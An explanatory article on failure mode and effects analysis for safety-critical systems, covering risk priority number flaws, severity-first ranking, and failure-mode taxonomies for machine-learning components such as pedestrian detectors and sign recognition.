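# Failure mode and effects analysis of safety-critical systems that use AI, and when severity should override the ranking

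## What is failure mode and effects analysis?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how a product could fail and which failures most need attention, ideally before the product goes into use. A team divides the system into parts or steps, asks how each could fail and how that failure would affect the rest of the system and the people near it, and records the answers in a table called a worksheet. The team then scores each failure, ranks the list and works down from the top. Hospitals, aerospace firms and makers of medical products use the method, and car makers require their suppliers to use it.

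Engineers now also apply FMEA to systems that use AI, such as driver assistance and clinical software. In these systems, as in older ones, the usual rank combines how bad a failure is with how often it happens and how easily it escapes notice, so a failure that could kill someone can rank low if the other two scores are small. Some organisations therefore review the worst failures whatever their rank, and engineers disagree about whether they should.

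### The steps, followed along one row

*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods and Their Integration* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) divides failure mode and effects analysis into six stages. Other guides have seven or eight, but the order is much the same in all of them.

A wheel-speed sensor is a good first example because it is simple, contains no AI and can contribute to a fatal crash. It measures how fast a wheel turns and sends the value to the brake control module, the computer that runs the antilock brakes (ABS). ABS rapidly releases and reapplies brake pressure so that a wheel does not lock and skid under hard braking. Volpe, a US government research centre, analysed a generic brake system of this kind in a 2018 report for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The function, cause, effects and remedy in the example follow that report. The scores are illustrative, because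 Volpe was not analysing a specific design and so had no data for scoring occurrence or detection.

The team starts by defining where the system begins and ends, what each part is for, and how well each part must do its job. The sensor's function, for example, is to report the speed of its wheel within a stated tolerance and delay. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), long the reference text for the method, also requires block diagrams, which let an analyst trace a failure from one part to the next.

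Next the team lists failure modes, the specific ways in which a part, function or process step can fail to do what it should. For example, the wheel-speed sensor could give a reading below the wheel's true speed. Nobody can be sure of having thought of every failure mode, so procedures supply prompts. The Department of Defense has analysts check every output against a short list: it comes too early, fails to come on time, is intermittent, fails to stop on time, disappears during operation, or degrades. The NHTSA report lists six failure modes for the wheel-speed sensor, with 20 possible faults that could cause them, and 86 failure modes for the brake system and the systems connected to it.

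The team traces each failure mode's effects on the system, its users or bystanders. The military procedure records these effects at three levels. Locally, the sensor's output is wrong. One level up, the control module's program treats the wheel as still slipping and keeps lowering its brake pressure. At the level of the whole car, the car slows less than it should when the driver brakes, and may hit the vehicle ahead.

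The team also looks for the causes of each failure mode. Here the cause is a short circuit inside the sensor. Barsalou (2022) points out in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* that an event's label depends on the part under study. The false reading is a failure mode on the sensor's row and a cause on the control module's.

The analyst considers each failure as if it were the only one in the system. The Department of Defense makes an exception for a failure that gives no sign that it has occurred. In that case, the analyst must also consider the effects of a second failure combined with the hidden one.

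The team then lists the existing controls. Some prevent the cause, such as a design rule on the spacing between conductors. Others detect the cause or the failure mode, such as a factory inspection or a self-test while the car is running. Suppose this car has an electrical self-test that catches a dead sensor but misses one that gives a wrong but believable reading.

Scoring comes only now, usually on three scales from 1 to 10:

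- **Severity (S)** is how bad the effect is. A 10 usually means death or serious injury, and a 1 means an effect that the user hardly notices.
- **Occurrence (O)** is how often the team expects the cause or failure. A 1 means almost never.
- **Detection (D)** is how likely the failure is to escape notice before it does harm. A 10 means that the controls almost never catch it.

The detection scale is counterintuitive because a high score means poor detection. Even people who know the method well reverse it. Barsalou ties a 10 to very poor or absent detection in one passage but writes in another that high values mean a high chance of detection. A worksheet with the scale reversed would give better scores to teams that are worse at detecting failures, so the direction is worth checking before reading any D score.

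Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, RPN = S × O × D, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. Teams use the RPN to rank the rows of an FMEA, which can number in the hundreds. Many organisations also require action on any row whose RPN reaches a set threshold. The sensor has S = 10, O = 3 and D = 7, so its RPN is 210, and with a threshold of 100 the team must act. Multiplying the scores has serious flaws, and a 2019 car-industry handbook replaced the RPN with a table of ratings called Action Priority.

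The team adds a plausibility check, which compares the four wheel speeds with one another and with the car's measured deceleration. If one sensor's reading is inconsistent with the rest, the control module switches ABS off and lights an amber warning lamp. The NHTSA report gives this response as an example. The team then scores the row again.

| Worksheet column | Before the action | After the action |
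|---|---|---|
| Function | Report the speed of one wheel | Same |
| Failure mode | Reading below the true speed | Same |
| Cause | Short circuit inside the sensor | Same |
| End effect | Car slows too little; possible fatal crash | Same, if the fault escapes the check |
| Controls | Electrical self-test | Self-test and plausibility check |
| S | 10 | 10 |
| O | 3 | 3 |
| D | 7 | 2 |
| RPN | 210 | 60 |

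The check improves only detection. It doesn't make the short circuit rarer or protect the driver if a false reading gets past it, so severity stays at 10 even though the row falls below the threshold. The remedy, switching off ABS, also needs its own row because the wheels can lock without it. The NHTSA report acknowledges that switching off a function can itself add to a hazard, but says this may be better than letting a faulty one act on the brakes.

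The analysis is only as useful as the changes it leads to. The Department of Defense said the greatest criticism of it was probably its limited use in improving designs, and blamed this on teams that started late or worked apart from the designers.

### Functional, design and process FMEA, and FMECA

The sensor row could belong to more than one type of analysis. In a functional FMEA, analysts start from what the system must do and work out how each function could fail, whatever hardware performs it. This suits the early stages, before anyone has chosen the parts, which is why Volpe used it. "Wheel speed reads too low" is a typical entry.

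A design FMEA examines an actual design and can go down to single components. One cause it would list is two conductors that short-circuit because they sit too close together. A process FMEA examines the steps by which people or machines make or do something. It covers events such as a wrong current setting on a welding machine, which can happen even when the design is sound. Car makers normally do the design analysis first, then the process analysis. SAE's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in Design* (2000), guidance that Chrysler, Ford and General Motors wrote together, covers both products and the processes that make them.

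FMECA, with a C for criticality, is FMEA plus a separate step that ranks the failure modes by severity and probability. In the military version the analyst first places each failure mode in one of four severity categories, from catastrophic (it may cause death or the loss of an aircraft, tank or ship) down to minor (it causes only unscheduled repair). Where failure data exist, the analyst then calculates a criticality number:

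C<sub>m</sub> = β × α × λ<sub>p</sub> × t

Here λ<sub>p</sub> is the failure rate of the part, α is the share of its failures that take this form, β is the probability that the failure mode, once it occurs, leads to the loss, and t is the operating time. Suppose a sensor fails twice in a million hours, 30% of its failures are low readings, and one low reading in ten ends in a crash. For a one-hour trip the result is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.000002 × 1, or about six crashes in a hundred million trips. Without failure data, the analyst picks one of five probability levels, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely".

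Unlike the RPN, this number's formula has no separate term for detection and leaves out severity. The analyst calculates the number within a severity category, so a low frequency cannot offset a deadly effect in the calculation. The names do not reliably reflect the difference, since a car maker's worksheet with an RPN column also ranks failure modes, but the industry still calls it an FMEA.

### Origins

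The earliest documented description of the procedure is the US military's MIL-P-1629, from 1949. Other accounts begin with aerospace engineers around 1960, or with NASA. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that authors disagree about both the year and the inventor, and that some credit Ford with creating the method in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then. The later dates make more sense as stages in the method's spread. NASA's contractors used variants in the early 1960s, and NASA issued its own procedure for the Apollo programme in 1966. Ford began using the method for cars in the 1970s. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors published a joint manual in 1993, which SAE's standard J1739 soon replaced (Carlson, McCullen and Miller, 1995, *Why SAE J1739?*). Hospitals adopted the method later, and the work on health care facilities that Barsalou cites dates from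 2003. The best-known version of the military procedure was published in 1980. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1998 without a replacement, but engineers still use it.

### Learned components

The 1980 procedure was written for hardware and states that it "does not apply to software". Analysts have since extended the method to programs that people write line by line. Learned components differ even more from hardware. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour was fitted to data, not written as explicit rules. To build a pedestrian detector for a car, for instance, engineers collect many images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and a training procedure adjusts the detector's internal numbers until its output matches the marks closely enough. No engineer writes down what a pedestrian looks like, and nobody can read the detector's rule from the finished numbers the way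 they can read a circuit diagram.

FMEA makes two assumptions that are hard to meet for a learned component. The first is that engineers can specify the component's function. The Department of Defense wants failure defined "in terms of performance parameters and allowable limits" for each output. That is easy for a wheel-speed sensor, because an instrument can measure the true speed and a reading is either within tolerance or outside it. Limits are harder to set for a function like "detect pedestrians". Engineers must decide how to treat a person half hidden behind a van, a child in a costume and a cyclist who has dismounted, and the list of such cases has no natural end. They use machine learning largely because they cannot write the full specification, and without one it is harder to say which outputs count as failures.

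The other assumption is that experience can supply failure rates. Under the military procedure, analysts preferably get these rates by testing the actual equipment under the actual conditions of use. Otherwise, they use a handbook of failure rates for electronic parts, or records of similar items in similar service. This works because parts of one type, made and used in the same way, tend to fail at similar rates. But a detector's errors depend mostly on the scene in front of the camera. The same detector may do well on dry city streets and badly on a wet road at night, and after retraining it is in effect a new part with no service record. Measuring how often it errs on a set of test images is still useful, but the result holds only for that mix of images, and the O score has to reflect the conditions the detector will encounter on the road.

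## What goes wrong when three scores are multiplied into one number?

The risk priority number is a product of three ranks, S, O and D, so it does not measure expected harm, even though it resembles the usual formula of how bad an outcome is times how likely it is. Critics have objected to the multiplication for more than twenty years, and the flaws they describe explain how a failure that could kill someone can rank below one that a customer would barely notice.

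### Ranks and quantities

FMEA scores are ordinal, which means they give only an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, or that the step from 4 to 5 is the same size as the step from 8 to 9. In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, Wheeler (2011) explains which arithmetic each kind of scale allows. Addition needs an interval scale, on which every step is the same size. Multiplication needs a ratio scale, which also has a true zero, as length and weight do. Temperature in degrees Fahrenheit is an interval scale without a true zero, so 60 degrees plus 10 is 70, but 80 degrees is not twice as hot as 40. Wheeler calls the product of FMEA scores "nonsense squared", since the scores do not meet even the requirement for addition.

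When scores from ordinal scales are multiplied, the ranking depends on which numbers a team uses as labels. Any rising series of numbers labels an ordinal scale equally well. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) shows several for five grades from very low to very high, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Suppose a team grades two failures on two scales. Failure A is very high on one and very low on the other, and failure B is medium on one and low on the other. With the labels 1 to 5, A scores 5 × 1 = 5 and B scores 3 × 2 = 6, so B comes first. With the doubling labels, the same judgements give A a score of 16 × 1 = 16 and B a score of 4 × 2 = 8, so A comes first.

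If one failure scores higher than another on one scale and no lower on the other two, its RPN is higher whatever numbers the team assigns to the ranks, provided the ranks stay in the same order. The choice of numbers can change which failure ranks higher only when each is worse in some respect, as when a team compares a rare deadly fault with a common trivial one.

### If the scales are logarithmic, adding works better

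Many organisations tie the ranks to rates, so they are not wholly arbitrary. *Managing uncertainty of expert's assessment in FMEA with the belief divergence measure* reproduces an occurrence scale on which a 10 means a failure in at least one case in two, a 9 one in three, a 5 one in 400, a 2 one in 150,000 and a 1 one in 1.5 million. The steps are uneven, but each multiplies the rate by about 4.5 on average. Detection scales can be similar. The one in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) runs from a chance below 1 in 10,000 that a failure goes unnoticed to a chance above 1 in 5.

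Scales like these are roughly logarithmic: a step up multiplies the underlying quantity instead of adding a fixed amount to it. Suppose that a step multiplies it by the same factor, b, on all three scales. Then

risk ∝ b<sup>S</sup> × b<sup>O</sup> × b<sup>D</sup> = b<sup>S + O + D</sup>

and the sum of the ranks puts failures in the right order. The product often does not. Take b = 10 and compare a failure scored S = 10, O = 2, D = 2 with one scored 4 on every scale. The sums are 14 and 12, so the first failure carries a hundred times the risk of the other, yet its RPN is only 40, against 64. For a given sum, the product is largest when the three scores are equal. Multiplying therefore favours failures that are middling in every respect over those that are extreme in one, and a deadly failure that is rare and well controlled has about as uneven a set of scores as the scales allow.

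Car engineers already use a method that adds scores instead of multiplying them. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, they grade each hazard for severity, for exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises) and for how easily the driver can control it. Krisper describes these grades as logarithmic ranks that the analyst adds. Totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 correspond to four increasingly strict levels of safety requirements.

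Adding the scores is still an approximation, because it gives the right order only if one step represents the same factor on every scale. The occurrence scale above spans a factor of 750,000, while the detection scale spans about 2,000. Severity is even harder to fit to this requirement. Krisper points out that the FMEA severity scale combines four different kinds of effect (annoyances, loss of a secondary function, loss of a primary function and loss of safety), and no obvious factor relates an annoyance to a death.

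People who use the RPN often know about this problem. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) examines the checks that radiotherapy clinics make on individual treatment plans. It acknowledges that its O and D scales are "highly non-linear" but still multiplies the scores for consistency and convenience. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* also uses the RPN, but questions whether simply multiplying the scores is meaningful.

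### A thousand combinations, 120 numbers

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (Bowles, 2005) lists four flaws in the risk priority number (RPN). It multiplies ranks as if they were quantities, its scale has gaps, very different failures get the same value, and it responds unevenly to small changes in the scores.

Three scores from 1 to 10 make 1,000 combinations, but their product, the risk priority number (RPN), takes only 120 distinct values. No RPN can be a multiple of 11 or 13, because no score has either as a factor. The values also thin out towards the top: only 17 of the 120 are above 500, and there are none between 900 and 1,000. This makes thresholds hard to interpret. A threshold of 100 is less strict than it looks on a scale that goes up to 1,000, because 487 of the 1,000 combinations fall below it.

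The RPN takes so few values that many combinations of scores must share one, and Wheeler found that up to 24 do. His example is an RPN of 360, which 15 combinations share and which is higher than the RPN of 862 of the 1,000 combinations. One of the 15 is a hazardous failure that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three, and that engineers have a moderately good chance of catching during design (severity 10 × occurrence 9 × detection 4). Another is an equally common flaw in fit and finish that they cannot catch during design (4 × 9 × 10).

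Barsalou gives a similar pair. A failure with S = 10, O = 5 and D = 2 has an RPN of 100, and so does one with S = 2, O = 5 and D = 10. The first could kill someone, though the controls usually catch it, while the second almost always gets past the controls but is hardly noticed by the customer. A team that ranks failures by RPN alone has to give both the same priority.

Small changes in a score matter most when the RPN is near a threshold. Raising D by one point adds S × O to the RPN, an increase of between 1 and 100 depending on the other two scores. A failure with S = 10, O = 3 and D = 3 has an RPN of 90. If one team member persuades the others to raise D to 4, the RPN becomes 120. With a threshold of 100, whether the team must act on a potentially fatal failure then depends on one point of a score that is often a guess.

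### How a fatal failure drops below the threshold

When S = 10, the RPN is 10 × O × D, so it falls below a threshold of 100 when O × D is under 10, and below a threshold of 200 when O × D is under 20. The table shows how many pairs of O and D scores meet each condition.

| O | D scores that keep the RPN under 100 | Pairs | D scores that keep the RPN under 200 | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 9 | 1 to 10 | 10 |
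| 2 | 1 to 4 | 4 | 1 to 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 to 2 | 2 | 1 to 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 |
| 10 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **23** | | **42** |

Of the 100 possible pairs of O and D scores, 23 keep a failure of maximum severity below a threshold of 100, and 42 keep it below a threshold of 200. But a failure with S = 2 reaches 100 whenever O × D is at least 50, as it is for 21 pairs.

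These are shares of the possible scores, and real worksheets do not use every pair equally often. Krisper notes that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, which would keep some rows out of the low-scoring corner of the table. But engineers also put their best controls on the deadliest failures, which moves those rows towards that corner, so the share in real worksheets could be higher or lower than 23%.

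Some of these rows belong near the bottom of the list. A failure with O = 1 and D = 1 almost never happens and is almost always detected, so a team may reasonably spend its time elsewhere. The rows with an RPN of 90 are more worrying. With O = 9 and D = 1, the failure happens very often, and safety depends entirely on the controls that catch it. With O = 1 and D = 9, the controls catch very little, so safety depends on the team being right that the failure is rare. In either case, if one score is badly wrong, a dangerous failure has been left below the threshold.

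Ranks can also place the less harmful of two hazards higher. Krisper retells an example from Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a risk level to each combination of severity and frequency categories. Cox used the matrix in a US military standard to compare two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and one that spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably fall in the highest frequency category, but the one-ounce leak is rated medium risk because each spill counts as negligible in severity, while the ten-pound leak is rated high. The one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other. The order is wrong because the top frequency category has no upper limit, so a leak that happens 840 times a week gets no more weight than one that happens once.

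Krisper has another example that does involve multiplication. A car leaks half a litre of oil a week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every half-year. On four-point scales, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, and the plane scores 4 and 1. The car ranks higher, with a product of 6 to the plane's 4. But the plane leaks 200 litres a year, nearly eight times as much as the car, which leaks 26. Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 litres a year, which doesn't match half a litre a week.

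Cox also showed that a risk matrix can rank risks worse than chance when severity and frequency are negatively correlated. Good engineering tends to produce this correlation by making the worst events the rarest.

### Detection and linked scores

Krisper objects to the detection score in particular, asking whether a hazard is really less severe because someone can detect it. Better detection can cut the RPN sharply while the hazard stays the same, as when the plausibility check on the wheel-speed sensor reduced the RPN from 210 to 60.

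The objection is right about the hazard, but detection still affects risk. If the car catches nine false readings in ten and responds safely each time, it will have fewer crashes. However, D measures only whether someone or something notices the failure, and the benefit also depends on what happens next. An alarm that comes too late for the driver to act on does not prevent the crash. Lowering D also reduces the RPN as much as a proportional cut in severity or occurrence, so a team can get below a threshold by adding an inspection when it might have removed the cause.

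The scores also affect one another. *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Flaig, 2015) notes that a severe scratch is easier to see than a light one, and that a team's estimate of how often a failure occurs depends on how well its inspections find it. If the inspections are poor, the team records few failures and may give occurrence a low score.

In *Probability Distribution of Risk Priority Numbers in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Mahmoudvand, Fiori Maccioni and colleagues (2025) present a statistical model of the RPN that does not assume severity, occurrence and detection are independent. The model is Bayesian, meaning that it combines prior assumptions with data to produce probabilities. They tested it on simulated data and on two real sets of scores, one from an assessment of AI risks and the other from a study of fires at gas refineries. It fitted best by their tests,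 which included the Akaike information criterion, a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. A closer fit better describes how RPNs are distributed and how the scores move together, but it cannot show that an RPN of 200 means twice the risk of an RPN of 100, because the scores that go into it are still ranks.

### Repairs

Instead of multiplying the three scores, Wheeler would grade each from 1 to 5 and write them side by side as a code, with severity first, then occurrence, then detection. Each of the 125 combinations gets its own code, and sorting the codes ranks failures by severity, using the other two scores only to break ties. A reader of his column asked which of two codes from a longer scale, 799 or 811, was the higher risk. Wheeler's method puts 811 first, although that failure almost never happens and is almost always caught, while the failure coded 799 is nearly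 as severe, very common and hard to detect. The car industry's Action Priority also gives severity the most weight, but less rigidly.

Flaig would multiply the cost of a failure by its probability, instead of severity by occurrence, and divide the product by 11 − D, where D is the detection score. Cost and probability are real quantities, so multiplying them makes sense, but the divisor is still based on a rank. The method also requires putting a price on a death. One of his readers, an engineer, would leave safety failures out of the calculation, give them a severity of 10 and always act on them.

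Other methods adjust the weights or the scores. Multiplying S by a constant raises every RPN in the same proportion and leaves the order unchanged, so a weight has to be an exponent or part of a weighted sum, an option in Carnegie Mellon University's *Risk Priority Number* (2014). Zheng and Tang (2020), in *Deng Entropy Weighted Risk Priority Number Model*, use exponents and set them by how certain each expert is, so a score that an expert is unsure about counts for less. This reduces ties, but it also makes severity less important when experts doubt how bad a failure would be, which is an odd result for a safety analysis. Fuzzy versions let a score count as partly "high" and partly "very high", then combine the grades with if-then rules. According to the review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), they make scoring less subjective, but the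 rules need tuning and the approach scales poorly. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, rank failures directly from the verbal grades without converting them to numbers. The international FMEA standard has included alternative ways of calculating the RPN since its third edition (IEC, 2018).

### The defence: a way to order work

Defenders of the RPN can accept most of the mathematical objections and still argue that it was meant to organise work, not to measure risk. A team cannot treat every row of a long worksheet, so it needs an order to work in. One engineer replying to Wheeler called the RPN "an aid to engineering judgment and not a substitute for it". Another complained that arguments about scoring distract teams from properly describing failure modes, causes and controls, and said no scoring method will help without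 those descriptions. Wheeler thinks an FMEA done before production is better than nothing, provided nobody calculates RPNs.

Ranking by severity alone can also misdirect resources. Christopher Vallee, another of Wheeler's readers, described groups that keep assigning resources to work at 1,000 feet because a fall from there is so dangerous, even when the controls are working. He argued that the effort should go to work at 10 feet if that work is causing 60 incidents a month.

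Some experts on the method also reject fixed thresholds. Barsalou cites two, Netherton and Reid, but notes that some customers still impose a threshold on their suppliers. Without a threshold, the gaps in the scale matter less, and a one-point disagreement no longer determines whether a team has to act.

This defence justifies much of the method. The discussion that produces the scores is useful whatever the team does with them afterwards. The team can also safely compare a row's RPN with its earlier value when only one score has changed, as long as nobody treats the size of the drop as the size of the improvement.

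Using the RPN only to set the order of work does not fix the ranking, because the fuel leaks and the tied scores show that the order itself can be bad. Dropping the threshold does not remove the cut-off either, because Barsalou notes that teams start with the highest RPNs and stop when time or money runs out. A potentially fatal failure with an RPN of 90 then comes after every failure at 100 or above, including those the customer would hardly notice, and the team may never get to it. One of Wheeler's readers, who works in product development, has teams prevent this by sorting failures into three classes by severity and treating the most severe class first, using the RPN only to sort within each class.

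## What counts as a failure mode of a learned component?

The computer that runs a pedestrian detector can break, but the detector will miss some pedestrians even when the computer works correctly. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, advise engineers to assume that a learned component will fail from time to time. An analyst who looks only for broken parts will miss most of these errors. ISO 26262 likewise covers faults in hardware and software, and *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that its designers did not intend it for the performance limits of AI components.

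The analyst therefore has to define failure modes by the component's outputs. Researchers disagree about how finely to divide wrong outputs into categories, and about whether an output has to be wrong to count as a failure mode.

### Cause, failure mode and effect

Suppose the images used to train a detector include few people at night, and one night the detector fails to report a pedestrian in the road. The gap in the training images is a cause, the missed detection is the failure mode, and the effect is that the car does not brake and hits the pedestrian. Each belongs in its own column of the worksheet because each needs a different remedy. More night images would address the cause, a cross-check against radar could catch the missed detection, and a lower speed would make the collision less harmful.

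Published lists often mix these levels. One example is the catalogue of machine-learning failure modes that Microsoft published in 2019. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, the safety engineer Pai (2019) observed that many entries were failure modes of components, while others described the steps used to develop them. Failures in the training process deserve their own analysis, but on the component's worksheet they are causes. A team that lists both "too few night images" and "missed pedestrian" as failure modes of the detector may count one problem twice.

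As with the wheel-speed sensor, the label depends on the row. A missed pedestrian is a failure mode in the detector's row and a cause in the automatic brakes' row.

### The claim that there is only one failure mode

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki argued that machine learning brings new kinds of fault but no new kinds of failure. The new faults include flaws in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set. If a neuron in a running network randomly changes its connections, however, the fault lies in the software that runs the network, and ordinary methods apply. They argued that the new faults can only raise the component's error rate, and that every error is an incorrect output for some input. Most failures of ordinary software take the same form. They concluded that failure analysis is no different for a learned component and that the existing recommendations of ISO 26262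 apply.

The argument is a useful corrective to lists that treat bad training data as a failure mode, but it is too coarse for filling in a worksheet. By the same reasoning, a wheel-speed sensor would have only one failure mode, a wrong reading, yet the NHTSA report lists six. Engineers separate wrong readings into types because they have different effects, and a detector's wrong outputs also have different effects. A row labelled "incorrect output" would cover both a child the detector missed and a litter bin it reported as a person, so the team could not trace a single effect or choose a single control for that row.

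The claim also assumes that someone can tell which outputs are incorrect, which is hard without a full specification. For tasks that lack one, Salay and colleagues recommend partial specifications, such as a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. These can filter out some false detections.

### Dividing errors by class

Salay and Czarnecki later subdivided wrong outputs. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, describes a 2019 paper by Salay and colleagues as an FMEA of a classification model with an automated-driving case. Czarnecki's slides, *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, explain the main ideas of this classification FMEA, or C-FMEA.

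The analyst first arranges the classes in a hierarchy. In the sample hierarchy, "pedestrian" and "cyclist" sit under a foreground class, and the foreground and background classes sit under "any". The component can output an upper class when it is uncertain. For example, "foreground" means that the object is a pedestrian or a cyclist, without specifying which. Next, the analyst makes a confusion matrix, a table that pairs each true class with each possible output, and puts the cases in a safety-related order. Finally, the analyst works out what the car would do in each case under its driving policy and records both the added risk and the lost progress.

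With three true classes (pedestrian, cyclist and background) and five possible outputs, the sample hierarchy gives 15 cases. Three are exactly right, five are vague but true, and seven are wrong. The effects differ widely. If the output for a pedestrian is "foreground", the vagueness doesn't affect a car that gives way to pedestrians and cyclists alike. If the output is "background", the car has no reason to brake. If the output for a cow is "any", which does not rule out a person, a cautious car may slow down unnecessarily.

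The matrix is systematic because nobody has to think of each confusion separately. But it covers only the classes someone has listed, and it leaves out where an object is and when the output arrives. Czarnecki proposed related analyses for other tasks, including object detection.

*Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) built a hierarchy of classes from legal, safety and perception requirements, and found that the distance between two classes reflects the severity of confusing them only to a limited degree. The analyst therefore still has to trace the effect of each confusion. For example, misclassifying a motorway or a built-up area leads to a severe misjudgement of the permitted speed. Only two of the confusions between legal categories were candidates for erring on the safe side.

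### Accurate outputs that are dangerous

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) starts from the hazard, whereas the 2017 claim and the confusion matrix both start from wrong outputs. A hazard contribution mode is a way in which a learned component's output can put the wider system into a hazardous state.

The analyst assigns an output to a mode by measuring its error, which is its distance from the true answer or, where none exists, from the best value under the objective that training optimised. An output is accurate if its error is within a set bound, inaccurate but acceptable if the error is larger but still meets the component's requirement, and a failure if the error exceeds that requirement. The analyst then separately compares the error with a safety threshold derived from what the whole system can tolerate. This threshold may differ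 from the other limits, so an output can be accurate but unsafe, or inaccurate but safe.

The last step is to ask whether engineers anticipated this kind of output from the requirements and from validation, the testing done before release. This gives four modes, which Smith and colleagues illustrate with cars and an unmanned aircraft.

| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping system measures its distance from old, removed lane markings correctly, and the car drifts into the next lane |
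| Expected with error | Sensor and processing errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and a steering correction takes the car out of its lane |
| Unexpected and accurate | An aircraft banks left to avoid a head-on collision, the action with the highest reward in training, although the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right |
| Unexpected with error | A detector with good average test results misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, and the car does not brake |

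The lane-marking case is hard to reconcile with the view that every failure is an incorrect output, since the distance was correct. One could reply that the component's real task was to find the lane now in force, so the old marking was a wrong answer. Whether the output was incorrect then depends on whether the analyst defines the task by what the car needs or by the training labels. For an FMEA, it is safer to define it by what the car needs, because the labels may leave out a distinction that matters, as they do here if nobody marked which lines were obsolete.

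Smith and colleagues distinguish their modes from failure modes because some failure modes never contribute to a hazard, and an output can be hazardous without being a failure. They would use their modes alongside FMEA. They expect engineers to manage the anticipated modes mostly through better training data and testing, and the unanticipated ones more through runtime monitors and backup systems.

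In practice, expected and unexpected outputs are hard to separate, because a team can list only the outputs it has anticipated, and those are no longer unexpected. Smith and colleagues see little conceptual difference between the two groups, say their causes overlap, and do not claim that the modes are complete. The scheme's most useful addition to a worksheet is the prompt to ask when a correct output could hurt someone.

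### Value and timing

The 2019 handbook from the US and German industry associations AIAG and VDA gives car engineers a list of seven ways a function can fail, as prompts for identifying failure modes: no function, partial function, degraded function, intermittent function, unintended function, exceeding function and delayed function. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) adapts the list to systems that contain both physical parts and AI.

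They break the function's output into separate variables and identify the type of each. A continuous variable, such as distance, can be too high or drift over time. A categorical variable takes one of a fixed set of values, so it can only be right, wrong or absent; it cannot degrade or exceed a limit. They also added "early function" to the list so that engineers would consider outputs that come too soon and different teams would classify the same event the same way.

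Their example is adaptive cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed. Drivers have complained that such cars braked harshly after detecting too low a limit, or exceeded the limit after missing a sign. The sign-recognition system has two outputs, the limit (categorical) and the distance to where it begins (continuous), and it must finish processing each image before the next one arrives. For the categorical output, the scheme classifies failures by combining value and timing.

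| Limit reported | On time | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No failure | Unintended or early function | Intermittent function or no function |
| Wrong | Partial function | Unintended or early function | Unintended function |
| None | No function | No function | No function |

The analyst examines the distance output in the same way. The two outputs can fail separately. For example, the system may read the limit correctly but overestimate how far away it begins. The team then traces the effects of the failure modes and marks any with a possible safety or legal consequence for attention throughout the design.

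A correct limit that arrives late falls under one of two headings, depending on whether the car can make up for the delay. Campean and colleagues want the specification to grade delays beforehand, because judging a failure mode by its effect could bias the analysis of effects.

The categories are less helpful for wrong values. Reading 30 as 50 and reading 50 as 30 are both "partial function", although the first leads to speeding and the second to unnecessary braking. A team would need to split that entry by the direction of the error, much as the confusion matrix does.

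The case shows that engineers can apply the categories to an AI feature at the concept stage. It includes no comparison with a team using the old list, so it doesn't show whether the new list helps teams find more failures. Such evidence is scarce across the field. Martinez, Eguia and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Tree Analysis and Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, mapped 24 primary sources on how engineers apply the two methods to systems with AI, and called for more evidence from evaluations.

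### From a gap in the data to a failure of the system

Unlike these schemes, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) explains how a fault in training becomes a particular wrong output on the road. It describes a chain of five links. A cause, such as an incomplete specification of the task, leaves the model with an insufficiency, such as a poor ability to generalise beyond its training data. The insufficiency has no consequence until an input, which Burton calls a triggering condition, exposes it. The model then produces an erroneous output. This output passes through post-processing, which includes plausibility checks and comparisons with other sensors, and only an error that these fail to catch can become a safety-related failure of the system.

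Burton's worksheet excerpt for a pedestrian detector lists false negatives (missed pedestrians) caused by poor generalisation. The remedies are a more balanced training set during design and comparison with other sensor data during operation. False positives may be easier to deal with in operation, because post-processing can examine the false detection. A miss produces no detection to examine, so finding it requires a second source of information.

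Burton calls insufficiencies failure modes, whereas under the usual division an insufficiency is a cause and the erroneous output is the failure mode. Two worksheets for the same detector could therefore list quite different things under the heading "failure mode".

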